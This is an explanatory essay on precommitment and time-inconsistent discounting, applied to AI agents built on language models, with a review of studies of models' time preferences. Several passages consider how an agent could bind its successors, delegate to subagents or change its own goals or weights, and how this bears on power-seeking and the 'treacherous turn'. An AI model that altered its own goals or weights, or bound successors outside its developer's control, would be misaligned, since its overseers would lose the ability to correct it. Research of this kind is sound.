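# Precommitment devices for AI agents: how an agent could bind its later steps or successors, and how well each would hold

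## What is precommitment, and why would an agent want to bind its own later choices?

Precommitment means acting now to remove, penalise or discourage a choice that one expects to make later and already disapproves of. The standard example comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors into danger, and he wants to hear them and still get home. In the translation at the Perseus Digital Library, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him more tightly if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals to the men to free him, but they row harder and two of them add stronger ropes. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

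The story contains the four parts of any binding: an earlier self who makes a plan, a change he foresees in what he will want, a later self who undergoes that change and tries to quit, and an enforcer who keeps the later self to the plan. Here the enforcer is a crew, but it could also be an institution, a piece of code or a changed motive. The wax keeps the song from affecting the crew as it affects Odysseus, and his order describes in advance the plea they should ignore. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the crew know which Odysseus to trust. Both give orders in the same voice, and sailors ordinarily obey the latest order.

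In a Ulysses contract, a person authorises others to hold them to an earlier wish against a later one. Most precommitments are milder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who keeps meaning to save for retirement but keeps spending the money. She signs up for a scheme that diverts part of her pay into a fund, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. She can still quit, but the penalty and notice period discourage it. If she hates breaking promises, a promise to a concerned friend might work as well. The entry distinguishes such incentives from force, and its example of force is the ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast.

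### Why a ranking can change when nothing else does

Odysseus had a song to fear. A more ordinary cause of broken plans is the passage of time. People give a reward less weight the longer they must wait for it, which economists call discounting, and the usual model applies the same factor for every period of delay:

value now = δᵗ × reward

Here t is the number of periods to wait and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.9 per day. On Monday, 16 units due on Tuesday are worth 14.4, and 30 units due on Wednesday are worth 24.3. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 27. Both values have grown in the same proportion, so an agent that preferred to wait for the 30 units on Monday still prefers to wait on Tuesday.

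Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's), point out that almost no other way of discounting has this stability, and that rationality does not require the standard formula. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the formula in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. The formula does follow in one situation, when an agent can borrow and lend at a given interest rate i and therefore discounts money at δ = 1/(1+i).

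Their counterexample gives a unit t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). On Monday, an agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units immediately and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 counts for ½ × 16 = 8 and the 30 for ⅓ × 30 = 10, so the agent hopes it will wait. On Tuesday, the 16 counts in full and the 30 for only ½ × 30 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. The choice changes because a Wednesday unit counts for two thirds as much as a Tuesday unit when judged on Monday, but only half as much when judged on Tuesday.

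An agent's preferences are time-inconsistent when its ranking of the same future options changes merely because time passes. The ranking changes through reweighing, in which the agent comes to give each cost and reward more or less weight without receiving new information. An agent that abandons a plan because it learns the plan will fail is responding to new information, as its earlier self would have wanted, and a device that prevented this would do harm. Reweighing is narrower than goal drift, which is an agent's departure over time from the goal someone gave it and might come from simple confusion.

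O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), work with a simpler form called present bias. Anything that happens now counts in full, and everything later is multiplied by an extra discount β, below 1, on top of δᵗ. Two future dates therefore keep their relative weights until the nearer one becomes the present. They suggest that on 1 February virtually everyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but that when 1 April comes most people would put the work off. If β is the only discount, then on 1 April the seven hours weigh 7 and the eight later hours weigh 8β, so even a mild bias is enough to make someone postpone, as long as β is below 7/8.

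An agent has a reason to precommit only if it foresees that it will weigh its options differently later. A naive agent does not foresee this. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who plays video games today, sincerely believing he will clean his room tomorrow, and who believes the same thing again the next day. A sophisticated agent does foresee it, and might clean half the room today or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room stays dirty. O'Donoghue and Rabin read the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that some people are sophisticated, though they think most people also underestimate how far their later behaviour will stray. An agent that foresees the change but underestimates it would presumably bind itself too weakly.

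A sophisticated agent, which foresees its own lapses, can still do badly. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when the unpleasant part of a task comes first, even a slight bias toward the present can severely harm a naive agent, which keeps postponing, while a sophisticated one loses little. When the reward comes first, the same bias can severely harm the sophisticated agent instead. It expects to give in near the end, so it sees less point in holding out just before that. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so it takes the reward much too early. Agents in their model cannot commit to a date in advance, so this loss is a fair indication of what a sophisticated agent could gain from a commitment device that works.

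### Does a rational agent need a device?

An agent can be time-inconsistent and still rational as economists define it, since it can rank its options coherently at each moment and act on that ranking. Miller and Yampolskiy compare the agent's earlier and later selves to two people who disagree. They argue that the earlier self cannot just accept the later one's choice, because if it did, its present preferences would already include that acceptance and there would be no conflict. The disagreement gives the earlier self a motive to bind the later one.

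They also argue that an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This argument is weak, because the process that produces an agent's preferences need not pick a discount function at random from all the possible ones. They more plausibly suggest that a system that adopts human preferences may also adopt human inconsistency. Only experiments can show whether existing models have done so.

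Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent often needs precommitment devices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that adopting a plan can by itself change what it is rational to do later. Bratman thinks a planner is always under some pressure to keep a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that she should consider how she will see matters when the plan is over. On his view, a worker who would regret an empty retirement fund should save, even when she would rather spend.

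Gauthier and McClennen assess the agent's whole procedure of deliberation instead of the single act. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a sickening toxin the following afternoon. The money arrives before the time for drinking. Gauthier and McClennen therefore conclude that someone who did well to form the intention should then drink the toxin, which many people find absurd.

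The practical question can be answered without settling this dispute. An agent that is in fact resolute is already motivated to keep to its earlier plan. If an agent is not resolute, proving that it ought to be will not bind its later self.

### The parts of a language-model agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Many such agents run on a language model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes their design simply as a model using tools in a loop.

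The model consists of its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. The scaffold, or harness, is the code around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and decides when it runs. *SIA* (2026) defines the scaffold as the fixed part of an agent other than its weights, including the system prompt (standing text that precedes every call to the model) and the code that routes the model's tool requests to the right program. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as mediating between the model and its environment and structuring the model's reasoning and planning.

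At each step the model works from its context, the text that includes its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Context is finite, and the model recalls it less well as it fills up. Near the limit, some systems have the model summarise the history and start a fresh context from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. An instance is one running process of a model with its own context. Two instances of the same model share only their weights, unless the scaffold passes something between them. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that each new session begins with no memory of earlier ones.

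So the later self of such an agent may be a later step in the same context, or a new instance that, unlike Odysseus at the mast, doesn't know about the plan or the reason for it.

Memory files bridge part of the gap between sessions. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a Claude model can create, edit, rename and delete files that persist, and it has a standing instruction to check them before doing anything else. A subagent is an agent that another agent gives part of a task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, which documents a feature of the coding tool Claude Code, describes subagents that each have their own context, instructions, tools and permissions, and report back a summary.

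A successor is a later model that takes over an agent's role, with different weights. Scaffolds can outlast the models they were written for. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this habit, so the resets became unnecessary.

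The agent can write to some of these parts. Its developer, or the business that deploys it, holds the others.

| Part | Can the running agent normally change it? | What the developer or deployer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Training, storage, the choice of model |
| Scaffold | No | System prompt, tools, permissions, when the agent runs |
| Context | In part: its own output joins the context, and it may write the summary at compaction | The system prompt and the rules for trimming |
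| Memory files | Yes, including deletion | The storage, and the application that carries out each operation |
| Subagents | Often: it can hand over tasks and may write a subagent's instructions | Tool limits, and administrators' definitions that override others of the same name |
| Successor | No | Training it and putting it into service |

These design habits vary. *SIA* describes a system that updates both its scaffold and weights. Anthropic has moved the other way with its hosted agents. An early version kept the harness, the session log and the model's working environment in one container, so code the model wrote ran alongside credentials. The later version puts the harness and credentials outside that environment and keeps an append-only log of everything that happened.

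The division makes any binding difficult, because an agent's later self can usually rewrite whatever the agent can write, and the agent needs the developer's help to bind itself with anything else. Timing is another difficulty. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that agents cannot keep, gives the example of "I'll remind you tomorrow", which is empty if the agent will not be running tomorrow and nothing in its set-up will start it.

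### What is at stake in long plans

Several writers have argued that capable AI systems would seek power whatever their final goals. Miller and Yampolskiy cite Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. In 2008, Omohundro proposed that such systems would have a basic drive to preserve their utility functions, which formally state what they want. Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", an AI's plan to turn against humanity only after it becomes strong enough to win.

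Under such a plan, the system gives up things it wants now, perhaps for a long time, for a reward that comes at the end, if at all. Arguments of this kind usually depend on the system ranking the reward above the sacrifices at every step, as it did at the start. A system that reweighs them might not, because each day's sacrifice counts in full that day while the reward is still far off. It may then drop a plan it once preferred. A sophisticated system will foresee this and either never begin or look for a way to bind itself. How reassuring reweighing is therefore depends on whether the bindings available to an AI agent would hold. Whether they would hold also matters for long projects that people want an agent to finish.

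An agent could try to bind its later choices in four ways. It could write instructions in its context or memory files for later steps and instances to follow. It could rely on a fixed scaffold, which is code outside the model that prompts for the plan's next step or blocks departures from the plan. It could change its own goals or weights so that its later self has no motive to abandon the plan. Or it could delegate the plan to subagents or a successor.

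## When does reweighing defeat a long plan, and what is a binding worth?

The economist Strotz concluded in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that a person who picks the best plan for the years ahead generally will not follow it if he is free to reconsider, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Whether a plan survives can depend on whether a person weighs a future pleasure by its calendar date or by how far away it is. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on September 26, his birthday. If he values it because of the date, it will count for as much in January as in August, but if he discounts it for its distance, he may reweigh it as the day approaches. He proved that when the discount depends on distance alone, only the δᵗ formula guarantees that a plan survives reconsideration. He called this the "harmony case".

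### Which kinds of discounting keep a plan stable

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discounting may change with age. At each time k, such an agent has a list of discount weights (unrelated to the weights of a model), one for every date still ahead. Write d(k, t) for the weight it gives at time k to a reward at date t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if each later list is a rescaling of the first:

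d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t), for every date t from k onwards

Here αₖ is a positive number that depends only on k. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans. But if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, there is always a pair of rewards, one for each date, that the agent ranks one way at first and the other way later.

To derive Strotz's result, suppose the weights depend only on delay, and let f(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. One step later, a reward that had weight f(n+1) has weight f(n). The new weights are a rescaling of the old ones only if f(n) = α × f(n+1) with the same α for every n. Each weight is then a fixed fraction of the one before it, which is geometric discounting. Present bias does not meet this condition. With β = ½ and no other discounting, the weights are 1, ½, ½, ½ and so on. One step later, the weight of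 the second date has doubled to 1, while the weight of the third is still ½.

Other kinds of discounting can be consistent if the weights may depend on the calendar date. An agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed final date, and ignores everything after it, never changes its plans. If the cutoff instead moves so that the agent always looks two steps ahead, the agent can get the worst possible result.

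Lattimore and Hutter let an agent of this second kind choose at every step between taking a reward and waiting. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. At the first step the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to take the 2/3. At the second it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it goes on waiting forever and earns nothing. A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9 takes the 3/4 at the third step. Many game-playing programs also have a moving window, since they search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious harm is rare there because few games have rewards like these.

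Slight inconsistency does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as the value the first self places on its best plan, minus the value it places on what its later selves will actually do. The gap between two lists is their total difference over the dates still ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss cannot exceed the sum of the gaps between successive lists, plus the gap between the first list and the last, plus a small allowance for rewards too late to matter. Rounding errors in a geometric formula therefore can't ruin a plan. But the gaps add up, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a case where the loss comes close to the limit, so a small change repeated over very many steps could still do a lot of harm. A β of ½ creates a gap of ½ at every step, which is not a small change.

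### What foresight can do without a binding

In Strotz's account, an agent that expects to reweigh can either precommit or give up its favourite plan and choose the best of the plans it will actually carry out. According to Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, Strotz's analysis of the second option was flawed, and the economist Robert Pollak corrected it in 1968. Pollak also apparently introduced the terms "naive" and "sophisticated". He found that with one common utility function, the logarithm, naive and sophisticated planners save the same amount, so foreseeing the reweighing doesn't always change behaviour.

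The usual method now is to treat the agent at each step as a separate player who controls only that step, and to reason backwards from the end. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the first self can take 4 units immediately, or take 1 unit and leave the second self to choose between 3 units straight away and 1 unit followed by 3 more. The first self values taking the 4 units at 8, and the two continuations at 5 and 9. It prefers the 9, but the second self weighs things differently and would choose the continuation that the first self values at 5. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4 units, worth 8 to the first self, while a naive one ends up with 5. Foresight therefore gains 3, and binding the second self would gain only 1 more. To a sophisticated agent, a binding is worth what it adds to the best result that foresight can achieve alone.

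A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of choices, one for every situation, that no later self has a reason to depart from given what the others will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists for every agent and environment of the kind they study, but there can be several. Their two-step agent has two. In one, it would take the reward at any odd step and wait at any even step, so it takes 1/2 at once. In the other, it would take the reward only at even steps, so it waits one step and gets 2/3. The first self prefers the second equilibrium, but waiting benefits it only if the second self also expects the third to wait, so foresight alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the selves will follow.

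O'Donoghue and Rabin found that foresight helps when costs come first and can hurt when rewards come first. The same contrast holds for much more complicated tasks, which Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, represent as networks of states joined by steps. When each step has a cost and the agent must reach the goal, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most 1/β times that of the lowest-cost route, while a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the network. When the steps carry rewards instead, the naive agent always collects at least a fraction β of the best total, but the sophisticated agent may collect almost nothing.

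Their example of the second case is a prize that grows while the agent waits. Suppose β = ½ and the prize is 1 on the first day, then 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and finally 13.03 on the fifth. On the fourth day the agent would take the 6.86, because the 13.03 counts for only 6.52. Expecting this, it would take the 3.61 on the third day, since half of 6.86 is only 3.43. By the same reasoning it would take the 1.9 on the second day, so it takes the 1 on the first. If a binding removes only the option of taking the prize on the fourth day, the agent waits until the fifth and gets 13.03 instead of 1.

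### A plan that fails at its last step

An example shows what a binding has to achieve. An agent with β = ½ and no other discounting counts the present cost in full at each time and everything later at half. It considers a project that costs 2 at time 1, 2 at time 2 and 12 at time 3, and yields 20 at time 4. The total cost is 16, so the project is worth doing.

| Time | Calculation | Value of going on |
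|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ × (20 − 2 − 2 − 12) | +2 |
| 1 | −2 + ½ × (20 − 2 − 12) | +1 |
| 2 | −2 + ½ × (20 − 12) | +2 |
| 3 | −12 + ½ × 20 | −2 |

A naive agent starts, spends 2 twice, and quits when it reaches the expensive step, having spent 4 for no reward. A sophisticated agent foresees the −2 at time 3 and never starts, because it would spend 4 on the first two steps for no reward. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives a shorter example with the same bias, in which a naive agent spends 1 towards a reward of 7 and then refuses to spend the remaining 4.

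In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a sophisticated agent never gives up partway, because it can tell in advance whether it would. This requires the agent to know its own bias accurately. In the three-step project, an agent that believes its β will be 0.6 or more expects to finish, and it makes the same mistake as a fully naive one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, agents who underestimate their bias can do as badly as naive agents, while agents who overestimate it can lose much less.

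Another bias, the reluctance to waste what one has already spent, might rescue the plan. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) combines it with present bias. At time 3 the agent has spent 4 and is only 2 short of wanting to continue, so a moderate reluctance would keep it going. The paper also has an example where the reluctance does harm. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will feel driven to finish two projects in the last week at a high cost, so it does not start.

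### How reliable must a binding be?

Suppose the agent can arrange at time 0 for something to hold it to the third step, and that this binding works with probability q. If it works, the agent pays 12 and receives 20, a net gain of 8. If it fails, the agent quits at time 3 with nothing more to pay or receive. The plan's value is then:

At time 0: ½ × (−2 − 2 + 8q) = 4q − 2

At time 1: −2 + ½ × (−2 + 8q) = 4q − 3

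At time 2: −2 + ½ × 8q = 4q − 2

The agent will take the first step only if 4q − 3 > 0, or q > 3/4. The condition is strictest at time 1, when the agent faces an immediate burden and another small one is still to come. If q is between 1/2 and 3/4, the agent at time 0 wants the plan to go ahead but knows it will not start. It would then need a second binding, on the first step.

Without the binding, the agent never starts the plan and gets 0. With it, the plan is worth 4q − 2 at time 0, so that is the most the agent would pay for the binding then, provided q is above 3/4. A perfect binding is worth 2, one that just clears the threshold is worth about 1, and one just below it is worth nothing by itself. If the agent can buy only at time 1, the most it will pay falls to 4q − 3, or 1 for a perfect binding, because by then it gives the first cost more weight.

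A penalty could replace force. At time 3, continuing is worth 2 less to the agent than quitting, so a fine of slightly more than 2, due immediately if it quits, would keep it going. A fine due later counts for half and would have to exceed 4. Collins's *Commitment* works through a similar case in which a smoker stakes money on not smoking. If the stake is large enough, the smoker never loses it, so it adds nothing to the expected cost of the plan. A larger fine can also make up for an enforcer who collects only some of the time, whereas a rope that is likely to break has to be replaced with a better one.

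But an agent that underestimates its bias may choose too small a fine. If it believes β will be 0.55, it expects to be only 1 short at time 3, so a fine of 1.5 seems large enough. It is actually 2 short, so it quits and pays the fine on top of the 4 it has already spent. It would have done better with no binding and an accurate estimate of its bias.

These calculations assume the plan stays worthwhile. Suppose instead that there is a probability p that the reward has vanished by time 3, and that a perfect binding forces the agent to pay the 12 anyway. The plan's value at time 1 falls from 1 to 1 − 10p, so the agent will refuse to start if p is above one in ten. If the binding releases the agent whenever the reward has vanished, the value is 1 − 4p, and the agent will refuse only if p is above one in four. A binding that releases the agent in response to new information, but not reweighing,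 is therefore worth considerably more than an equally strong one that treats both the same way.

Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty explained why people don't precommit more often, since they will also give something up to keep their options open. Laibson's *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* gives a numerical example, in which an agent with a β of 0.7 has a single task to do. The effort the task takes varies from day to day around an average of $20, with a standard deviation of $11.55, and each day of delay costs $5. Even a sophisticated agent offered a free deadline prefers to stay flexible and pick a day when the task is easy.

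Laibson finds other realistic cases where the agent would accept a free deadline. But if the deadline costs $5 to set up, the agent accepts it only when the daily variation and the cost of delay are both very small or both very large. Sophisticated agents lose too little from procrastination to pay much for a deadline, and partly naive agents don't expect to lose much. These results concern one-off tasks with a mild bias. The three-step project is different because without a binding the agent loses the whole plan.

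### Which shapes of plan need a binding?

The three-step project fails because its largest cost comes last. A general rule shows when this happens. At any step, let the surplus be the reward minus the cost of that step and of all later steps. Then:

value of going on = β × surplus − (1 − β) × cost of this step

With β = ½, the agent continues only if the surplus is at least as large as the cost of the next step. The surplus excludes past costs, so it grows with every step. If costs stay level or fall, the first step is therefore the hardest, and an agent that takes it will finish. If costs rise, the agent may stop partway.

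The table applies the rule to four plans, each with a reward of 20 at time 4. Values at later times assume the agent has reached that point in the plan.

| Costs at times 1, 2 and 3 | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Result without a binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 12 | +2 | +1 | +2 | −2 | A naive agent quits at the last step; a sophisticated one never starts |
| 6, 6, 6 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +4 | Neither starts |
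| 12, 2, 2 | +2 | −4 | +7 | +8 | Neither starts |
| 4, 4, 4 | +4 | +2 | +4 | +6 | Both finish |

At time 0 the agent favors the plan with three costs of 6, but it abandons the plan as soon as the first cost is due. Only the first step needs a binding, because the agent will take the other two willingly. This binding doesn't have to be reliable, because the agent loses nothing if it fails before the first cost. If it holds with probability q, the plan is worth q at time 0, which is positive for any q above zero. A binding on the last step of a plan with rising costs has to be much more reliable, because the agent incurs the early costs before finding out whether the binding will hold.

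Dividing a plan into smaller steps also helps. An agent facing three equal steps that total 16 units of effort will fail at the first, but if it divides the same effort into five or more equal steps, it will complete them all without a binding. This works because present bias gives extra weight only to the effort due now, however distant the reward is. The result therefore depends heavily on how long the "present" lasts for a given agent. Theory cannot determine that length, or whether existing models discount in this way at all.

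A large enough reward removes the need for a binding. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent will complete any task whose reward is at least 1/β times the cost of the cheapest route, or twice that cost when β = ½. The plans that fail in the table have thin margins, with costs of 16 or 18 against a reward of 20. Present bias alone would be a weak obstacle to a plan with an enormous expected reward, which matters for any argument that present bias would deter an AI system from seeking power.

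A naive agent that can put a step off may also keep postponing it. With fixed dates, the agent facing costs of 2, 2 and 12 quits at time 3. If it could instead bear the cost of 12 a day later for the same reward, it would value that option at +4 and postpone, and it would do the same the next day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, show that naive people can postpone a project forever even when its costs are tiny compared with its benefits. They also find that naive people who design their own projects tend to divide the work in the way most likely to fail midway. For example, someone with 12 hours of work and a limit of 8 hours a day is inclined to do 4 hours on the first day and leave 8 for the second.

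A naive agent sees no need for a binding, so someone else has to supply it. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = ½ who must complete two projects in a three-week course. She plans to do both in the last week, but when that week arrives she finds the work too burdensome and drops the course. She finishes both if the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week, which removes only the option of leaving all the work until the end.

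## Do present AI agents reweigh the future as it approaches?

There is some evidence that language models are more inclined to choose a smaller reward when it is close in time, but changes in a question's wording can shift their answers just as easily. Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions about money. How an agent weighs downsides in the middle of a long task is still mostly unknown.

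Most of the studies measure how steeply a model discounts future rewards. This does not show whether it reweighs them as they approach, because a model that discounts at a constant rate, however steep, keeps its plans. To detect reweighing, an experimenter has to offer the same pair of rewards at two distances, for example $100 today or $110 in a month, and then $100 in a year or $110 in thirteen months. A model that takes the $100 in the first choice and the $110 in the second would presumably change its mind as the dates approached.

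### How patient are language models?

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. Each model named the question at which it would first choose to wait, and the researchers converted this into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted across nearly the whole range, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers varied widely.

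*EconEvals* (2025) found steadier choices when 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose on a user's behalf between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, a year or five years. The yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reliability score, where 1 means a single rate explains every choice, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. Giving the user a name made no significant difference.

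Most of these rates resemble ordinary returns on savings, so the models may just be calculating as a financial adviser would, which involves no reweighing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more impatient over one month than over longer periods. Present bias would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed cost of switching to the later payment.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, got very different answers from two methods. They began with a 27-item questionnaire designed for people, which offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later, and summarised the answers with a hyperbolic formula:

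value now = reward / (1 + k × days of delay)

Typical human subjects have a discount rate, k, of about 0.013, so a reward loses half its value after 77 days. On the questionnaire, the models' k was between 0.0016 and 0.0025, so the same loss takes 400 to 625 days. The researchers then varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where each answer changed. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these points implied an average k of 0.076, about 30 times the questionnaire figure. Its answer changed at some point on 26 of the 27 items, but on only 10 when it reasoned in writing first. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate access to the money.

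Even the questionnaire results do not match those of *EconEvals*. At Claude's k of 0.0016, $100 today is worth as much as $104.80 in a month. The Claude models in *EconEvals* would have accepted about $101 or less in a month in place of $100 today.

Older estimates differ even more. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) put GPT's discount rate at roughly 170% to 220% a year, depending partly on the language of the question. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found every model it tested more impatient than people, the opposite of the 2026 questionnaire result. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the terms for waiting improved.

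One difficulty is that some models' choices depend on the order of the options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the larger sum when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum 96% of the time when it was second and 92% when it was first, so it preferred to wait. Other versions of the question set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The best models chose that option at least 95% of the time, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 mostly took whichever option came first.

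### Does the ranking reverse as the dates approach?

A questionnaire that always offers the smaller sum today cannot show a reversal. The list that Mazyaki and colleagues used is also limited because its earlier payment is a week away, and present bias affects only immediate payments. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), a study of people, estimated present bias (β) by combining choices between payment today and in one month with choices between payment in one month and in seven months.

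The shape of a model's discounting is indirect evidence of whether it reweighs the future, because a model that applied the same hyperbola afresh at every date would reverse some of its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and a geometric curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola also fitted better in larger models, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. But a hyperbolic discounter should demand a higher yearly rate for short waits than for long ones, and in *EconEvals* a single rate explained GPT-5's choices almost perfectly for waits from one month to five years. GPT-4o's reliability score there was lower, at 0.87, which leaves more room for a hyperbola.

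In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) had 20 models choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, using a seven-point scale across 1,000 test cases set in business. In one version the smaller reward was immediate, and in the other both rewards were far off. The researchers scored the difference from −1 to 1, with positive scores for models that leaned further towards the smaller reward when it was immediate. The average was 0.24, and no model scored below zero. GPT-4o scored 0.22, GPT-4o mini 0.03 and Phi-3.5 0.80.

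This is the most direct evidence of reweighing in any of these studies, but the score can be positive without a reversal. For example, ratings of 7 and 5 give 2/7, or about 0.29, though both favour the same option. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and each answer came from a separate call, so no agent went through the delay.

A stronger test would follow one agent through a task. At step 1 it would choose between a short and a long version of a job to be done at step 50, and at step 50 it would choose again, having learned nothing new. Models often answer the same question differently from run to run, so some agents would switch by chance, and the experiment would need a control group that chooses twice at step 1. If agents switched to the short version more often at step 50 than in the control group, that would be good evidence of reweighing.

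### Do answers about money show how an agent would act?

One reason for doubt is that the model neither receives the money nor waits for it. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model how it had reached its answer, it said it had simulated a likely human response and mentioned research on hyperbolic discounting. It had first switched at question 7, but when they gave it the list again, it switched at question 5. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but this one fits the unstable results.

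Hypothetical questions seem to measure people's time preferences well. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* found that people show the same preferences whether or not the payments are real. This gives little reason to trust models' answers to such questions, because models have no experience of being paid to draw on. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points to evidence that language models' stated preferences often diverge from their behaviour, and *EconEvals* leaves open whether its interest rates carry over to other settings.

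The best reason to take the answers to sooner-or-later questions seriously is that, in one model, whatever produces them also affects other output. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the choice between sooner and later in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 mainly to layers 17 to 35. When they replaced activity there with activity from a prompt with a different time horizon, the model's preference shifted. Adding a fixed pattern of activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Similar changes moved the model's free writing from emergency measures towards strategy.

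*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing real conduct, because its 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose. Each model chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. For the same amount of output, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models. Tedium therefore seems to count against a task. But the models always chose just before starting, so the experiment cannot show whether tedium counts for less when it is far off.

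On balance, the money questions are better evidence of how a model would advise a saver than of whether it would finish a long project.

### What might training produce?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful behaviour. Many of its algorithms use geometric discounting, with the factor written γ instead of δ. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. An agent that learned exactly this objective would be impatient, but its preference between two future rewards would not change as they approached.

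Averaging γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1, instead of using a single γ, gives exactly 1/(1+t), the weighting that made Miller and Yampolskiy's agent abandon its Monday plan on Tuesday. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues used this kind of averaging to build game-playing agents that discounted hyperbolically. Training on human text might unintentionally have a similar effect, since the text mixes the judgements of patient and impatient people. The text also contains many examples of ordinary human impatience that a model could imitate.

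Much training also happens in short episodes, and nothing after an episode ends affects the reward. An agent might learn to care equally about everything up to a fixed end date, which would keep its plans stable, or it might learn to look a certain number of steps ahead from wherever it is. With the second habit, in a task much longer than its training episodes, it would have the moving window that led Lattimore and Hutter's agent to wait forever.

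Later rounds of training can change the result again. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-4B that had different later training. With a two-year deadline, one chose the ten-year investment 82% of the time and the other 50%. If an agent measured its own bias and chose a binding to match, the measurement might not apply to its next version.

### Four reasons a later step may abandon a plan

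Suppose an agent completes the first two steps of the three-step project, which cost 2 each, and stops at the third, which costs 12. It may have reweighed that last cost, but at least three other explanations are possible, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Why the agent stops | What has changed | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | How much the costs and rewards count | Precommitment |
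| Goal drift or forgetting | What the agent remembers or understands of its goal | A record that every step and instance reads, and checks of the work against it |
| Retraining by the developer | The model's weights, and perhaps what it values | The developer's agreement to continue the plan |
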